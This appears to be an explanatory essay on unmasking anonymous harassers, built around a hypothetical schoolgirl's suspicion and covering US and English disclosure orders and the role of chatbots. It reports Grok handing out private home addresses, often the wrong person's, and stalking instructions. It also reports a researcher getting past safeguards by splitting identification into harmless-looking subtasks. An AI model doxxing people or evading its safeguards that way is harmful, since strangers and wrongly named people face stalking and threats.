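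People who feel let down are probably more likely to answer such a request, so these figures may exaggerate how often reporting fails. Russell Webster's *Victims' experiences* (2024) summarises a larger YouGov survey of more than 3,000 victims of all kinds of crime. Of those whose crime had reached the police, 40% were dissatisfied with the response. Neither survey measured how often the police found the right person.

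### Suing an unknown sender in the United States

In the United States, someone can sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and then ask the court for a subpoena that makes a company disclose who holds the account. Hanna's parents could bring such a case for defamation on her behalf if, for example, the sender had publicly and falsely accused her of stealing from a school charity. Insults that only Hanna saw wouldn't count, because defamation requires that someone else see the statement.

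Many states follow a test from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, which a New Jersey appeal court decided in 2001. A software company wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. The trial judge let it seek the names of two posters who were current or former employees but refused for a third, and the appeal court agreed, the Digital Media Law Project explains. Skadden (2018) counts four parts in the test and the Digital Media Law Project counts five, but in substance a plaintiff has to do the following:

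1. Try to notify the anonymous poster, who can then object without revealing a name.
2. Identify the exact statements complained of.
3. Show that they would amount to a valid legal claim.
4. Produce evidence for that claim.

The judge then weighs the poster's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name. *Macao Music Group v Does*, a brief by the US campaign group Public Citizen, sums up the requirement as "showings, not just allegations".

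Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* in 2005. It kept the notice requirement, dropped the separate weighing at the end, and asked for enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, a request to end a case before trial because one side has too little evidence. Plaintiffs don't need to prove things they could learn only by knowing who the poster is. The court wanted to discourage people from suing first and asking questions later, according to a blog post on Templeton Watch (2017). Courts often treat the two decisions as one standard, which *Actions to Identify Anonymous Internet Posters on the Rise* calls the "Dendrite-Cahill standard", though states differ in the details. California requires the evidence and the notice but not the final weighing, according to Midpage's *ZL Techs Inc v Doe*.

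None of these steps requires the plaintiff to say who they suspect. A complete set of dated messages would help Hanna's application a great deal, but the shared insult and Joel's nervousness would not help at all.

A plaintiff can still choose the wrong target. A Maryland developer sued three anonymous posters over comments about his property, including one that called his Dunkin' Donuts shop dirty. A judge ordered a newspaper company to identify forum users, but the state's highest court reversed the order because the developer's complaint hadn't picked out the right ones, according to Maryland Courts. He only had to match comments with usernames, which is far easier than matching comments with people.

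These tests protect people who abuse a schoolgirl as well as employees who criticise a company. In *John Doe Subpoenas*, Gleicher (2008) argued that judges should distinguish online harassment from more valuable anonymous speech, because harassment can silence its targets. That seems right for a private person like Hanna, though she would still have to show that the messages were unlawful.

### The English disclosure order

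English courts can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a case in which the customs authorities had innocently processed unlicensed imports. The order makes somebody who was mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, disclose information about it. In Collier's case, the High Court set out four conditions:

- There is a good arguable case that somebody has committed a legal wrong against the applicant.
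- The person or company holding the information was mixed up in the wrong and so facilitated it.
- It has, or probably has, the information needed to pursue the wrongdoer.
- Disclosure is appropriate and proportionate in all the circumstances.

An applicant can't meet the first condition just by honestly and reasonably believing that a wrong has occurred, and can't use the order to "fish" for a case. The Law Gazette reports that one application was refused because a post on the forum Kiwi Farms did not itself show enough wrongdoing, and because of the privacy rights of the person the applicant wanted to identify.

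The woman in CTY v Google already had a suspect, as Hanna does. A YouTube account had posted comments saying that the police were investigating her for stalking. She believed that, outside the police, only she and her former partner, who had made the complaint, knew this. The judge, Mr Justice Coppel, called her suspicions "quite strong" but found "no conclusive evidence" that they were correct. Her former partner could have told his new partner, or other people, and any of them could have written the comments.

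In March 2026 Coppel had to decide whether the woman's claim against Google could go ahead. One argument against the claim was that a court shouldn't order disclosure for someone who already knows whom she wants to sue. He thought she had a real prospect of getting the order anyway, partly because the account holder had deleted the account and Google might have the only conclusive evidence. He ordered Google to preserve the account's data and scheduled a hearing for May. He did not order it to preserve records of who had watched her videos, because watching a public video isn't harassment.

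For someone in Hanna's position, asking for the account's records has a great advantage over accusing Joel. If he is innocent and the records are accurate, they will lead to somebody else, and he need never hear about it. Mills & Reeve describe applicants who had earlier sued two people over anonymous reviews. When new reviews appeared on Trustpilot, both people denied writing them, and the applicants asked for a disclosure order so that they could find and sue the person who did.

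### What the records leave open

An app's records might contain an email address, a phone number and the internet addresses from which someone used the account. An investigator may then need a second order to get the customer's name from the internet provider, and that customer might pay the bill without being the sender. If the sender gave a false name and hid their internet address, the records may not identify them. According to the evidence in Collier's case, even Twitter didn't know who ran the account.

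That case also shows that finding the account holder may not reveal who wrote the messages. Daniel Bennett, a barrister, accepted that he controlled the account and was legally responsible for it. He had said publicly that he set it up in 2010, that many people had been involved since 2013, and that he had not written or authorised certain tweets. When he was asked in court whether he had written the tweets in the case, he declined to answer, so the claimants still didn't know who the author was.

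An order to preserve or disclose records also doesn't mean the applicant's suspicion is right. In July 2026 the woman who had sued Google asked for a harassment injunction against another woman and for records from four local organisations. According to the High Court's *CTY -v- FTM (anonymity order)* (2026), the judge refused both and called the injunction application "totally without merit". The judge, Guy Vassall-Adams, had accepted Jahangir Ali's circumstantial case that January. The July decision doesn't show who wrote the YouTube comments either.

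### Cost and delay

Most victims will never use these orders, because they are slow and expensive. Collier and the other claimants issued their claim in February 2020, and the court decided it that July. An applicant for a Norwich Pharmacal order should expect to pay the company's legal costs and the reasonable cost of complying, although Stone King say the applicant may later recover these from the wrongdoer. In Ireland only the High Court can make such orders, which adds to the expense, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Who pays costs rule for Norwich Pharmacal orders confirmed*. A bill introduced there in 2024 would let a lower court identify anonymous posters.

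Many of the companies are also American, and an English court may be unable to compel them. Zabilowicz, in *Identifying wrongdoers*, recommends applying directly to a US court under Section 1782, a federal law that helps people obtain evidence for foreign cases. Judges usually decide these applications on paper, and the company normally has 30 days to comply or object. He says this often costs less in total than an English order. As a barrister who takes such cases, he has an interest in recommending them, but he also describes their limits. Google often complies, while X and Glassdoor have at times resisted. He adds that the free-speech protections behind the Dendrite test probably don't cover a poster who is neither American nor in the United States.

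In 2021 Neil and Donna Sands, a couple in Northern Ireland, complained about a 45-page thread of abuse on the gossip site Tattle Life. They sued in 2023 and hired private investigators to find out who ran the site, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Tattle Life legal saga shines a light on the murky world*. They won £300,000 by default. In May 2026 a judge cancelled the award because the couple had not properly served the court papers and had repeatedly failed in their duty of full and frank disclosure, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Sets Aside Judgment in Favour of Neil and Donna Sands* (2026). 39 Essex Chambers' *Tattle Life* (2026) adds that the court should never have granted the disclosure order.

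Full and frank disclosure means that someone who asks a judge for an order while the other side is absent must also present the facts and arguments against it. This is hard for a victim who feels certain, but Hanna would be ready for it if she had kept the evidence that doesn't fit Joel being the attacker.

### The Berkeley Protocol

A victim who can't afford a court order may be tempted to investigate online. Under the Berkeley Protocol, the professional standard for such investigations, investigators should be accountable, competent and accurate. For Hanna, accountability might mean recording each step so that someone else could retrace and challenge it. Competency would mean leaving style comparison to people who know its error rates, and accuracy would mean checking that the gaming account is Joel's before repeating the claim.

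But the protocol applies only to organisations' investigators, and nobody supervises Hanna or checks her work. To see how the principles could extend to volunteers, Dannhauser examined three organisations that use volunteers: Europol, Bellingcat and Trace Labs. In one public appeal, Europol shows objects from the background of child-abuse images, such as a shopping bag, and asks where they come from. The public can help without naming a suspect, and trained investigators interpret the answers.

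An organisation can design its appeal this way, but someone investigating alone has to set her own limits. She probably has access to a chatbot, even if she has no supervisor.

### AI companies' rules and what their systems do

A company's privacy rules may be a poor guide to how its chatbot behaves. xAI's terms of service prohibit using its chatbot, Grok, for "violating a person's privacy". Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes a test in which journalists at the technology site Futurism asked the free version of Grok for the addresses of 33 people who weren't public figures, with prompts as simple as a name and the word "address". Grok gave a correct current home address for ten of them, an old home address for seven and a work address for four. It refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests,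 citing privacy.

In about a dozen cases, Grok gave addresses and other details for the wrong person, and it often listed several people with similar names. Someone looking for a man who had threatened her could have gone to a stranger's home. Grok also gave phone numbers and relatives' addresses that nobody had asked for.

Futurism's test was small. It dates from December 2025, and newer versions of Grok may behave differently. It measured whether chatbots hand over addresses, but Hanna is asking, "Did Joel write these?" She has supplied the name herself and isn't requesting private facts, so a chatbot that never gave out an address could still tell her that Joel is guilty.

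A chatbot that refuses a direct request to identify someone may still do it in steps. Lermen and colleagues describe how another researcher, Li, got past an AI system's safeguards by splitting an identification into tasks that each looked harmless. Li tried this on interviews with 24 scientists and identified six of them.

### Three views of how far an assistant should help

Some people think an assistant should refuse to identify anyone. Sherman (2026) argues in *Dear Chatbots* against chatbots giving out personal details. The best argument for a strict rule is that the assistant can't check who is asking. A stalker can say he is the victim, and may believe it. The woman who wanted Google's records said her former partner was harassing her, while he had reported her to the police for stalking. A chatbot that heard from only one of them could not have told who was right. Futurism later found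 that Grok would also help with stalking itself (Harrison Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*).

Refusing works well when someone asks for an address or asks who is behind an anonymous account. It works less well for Hanna, who already suspects a particular person. If the assistant only refuses, she keeps her suspicion and takes it to her friends or to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

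Others think the assistant should help as fully as it can, because the user is a victim. Hanna doesn't know who the sender is, even though the sender knows her. Wealthy victims can hire lawyers and private investigators. An AI search costs a few dollars and takes minutes, so it could give a schoolgirl some of the same help before the evidence disappears. People who have waited months for the police to reply are likely to find this argument persuasive.

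But lawyers have to satisfy a judge before a company hands over its records. A chatbot faces no such check and has no way to obtain those records, so when the messages contain few clues, full help mostly means a more elaborate guess. A wrong guess harms someone who isn't in the conversation. The woman in AXB v CYD, who denies running the account, said three people had turned up at her address and that she had received death threats.

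A third approach is to help the user examine a suspicion without endorsing a name. The assistant discusses each clue, looks for other explanations, and helps the user take the evidence to someone who can obtain records. It won't search for the suspect's address or for more material about him. This approach makes the most sense for someone like Hanna because it takes her suspicion seriously and can also correct it.

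An assistant that tends to agree with its user may appear to examine the evidence while helping her build a case. An assistant could also overcorrect and treat every clue as worthless, which would be dishonest if one of them were strong. If the sender had accidentally used an account that Joel openly uses under his own name, the assistant should say that this points to him, and then ask who else could have used the account.

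### Hanna asks about Joel

Suppose Hanna pastes in the eleven messages and writes that she knows Joel sent them. He uses the same insult, he knows what she said in chemistry, and he looks nervous around her. She asks the assistant to confirm it and to say how likely it is, as a percentage. A good reply might be:

> I'm sorry. These are vicious, and you've had three weeks of them. Has the sender threatened to hurt you, or do you feel unsafe today? If so, it's important to tell an adult you trust or call the police now, and we can do the rest later. I can't tell from this whether it's Joel. Where else have you heard that insult, and how do you know the gaming account is his? Who was in the chemistry lesson, and who might have heard about it afterwards? Could Joel have known you suspected him when he looked nervous? Does anything not fit him? I won't give you a percentage, because I don't know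 how many other people fit as well as he does and I'd be making it up. I can help you write to your school tonight, and you can mention Joel as a possibility without saying he did it. Do you still have the original messages?

The assistant then has to take her answers into account. If only Joel and two other pupils knew about the remark in chemistry, it should tell her that this makes him more likely to be the sender. If she mentions the message that came during his school trip, it should tell her that this counts in his favour.

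She may insist on a number. If the assistant invents 92%, and she needs only 90% to publish Joel's name, she might publish it even though the evidence hasn't changed. Her friends would probably repeat the number without explaining where it came from. The assistant could instead explain what information a real estimate would need, such as how many pupils knew about the remark and how many of them use the insult.

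With her answers, it could then help her write something like this:

> Since 3 March I have had eleven abusive messages through an anonymous app. I've attached screenshots showing the dates and times. Message four mentions something I said in chemistry the day before. I don't know who is sending them. I have wondered whether it's Joel, because we had quarrelled and a friend says he owns a gaming account where one of the same insults appears. I haven't been able to check that. Message twelve came while he was on the school trip without his phone. Please ask the app to keep its records of the account, and tell me by Friday who is dealing with this.

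Hanna had asked about eleven messages, and the twelfth came up only because the assistant asked what didn't fit. The first sentence of her report should say twelve, and she should check the draft against her screenshots before she sends it.

### When the victim is right

If Joel did send the messages, this caution has drawbacks. Hanna wanted someone to believe her, and the assistant gave her a list of questions. If answering them delays her report by three days, she may receive three more days of abuse. A frightened person may also stop reading at "I can't tell" and never reach the offer of help. The assistant can limit the harm by asking about danger first, asking few questions, and offering to write the report in the same conversation.

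The cautious rule will also miss some correct identifications. Suppose Joel had used the anonymous account's username on a public profile with his photograph. An assistant that searched freely might find the profile in a minute, while a cautious one would leave the search to the school or the police, who might never look. This is a loss, and the rule is easier to defend if somebody competent reads the reports.

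If the assistant wrongly confirmed that Joel was the harasser, it would harm him. Even a correct confirmation would help Hanna less than it might seem, because a head teacher who has ignored twelve screenshots is unlikely to act just because a chatbot agrees with Hanna. The assistant can do more for her by helping her write a second report, to the police, that includes the date of the first report and the fact that nobody answered it.
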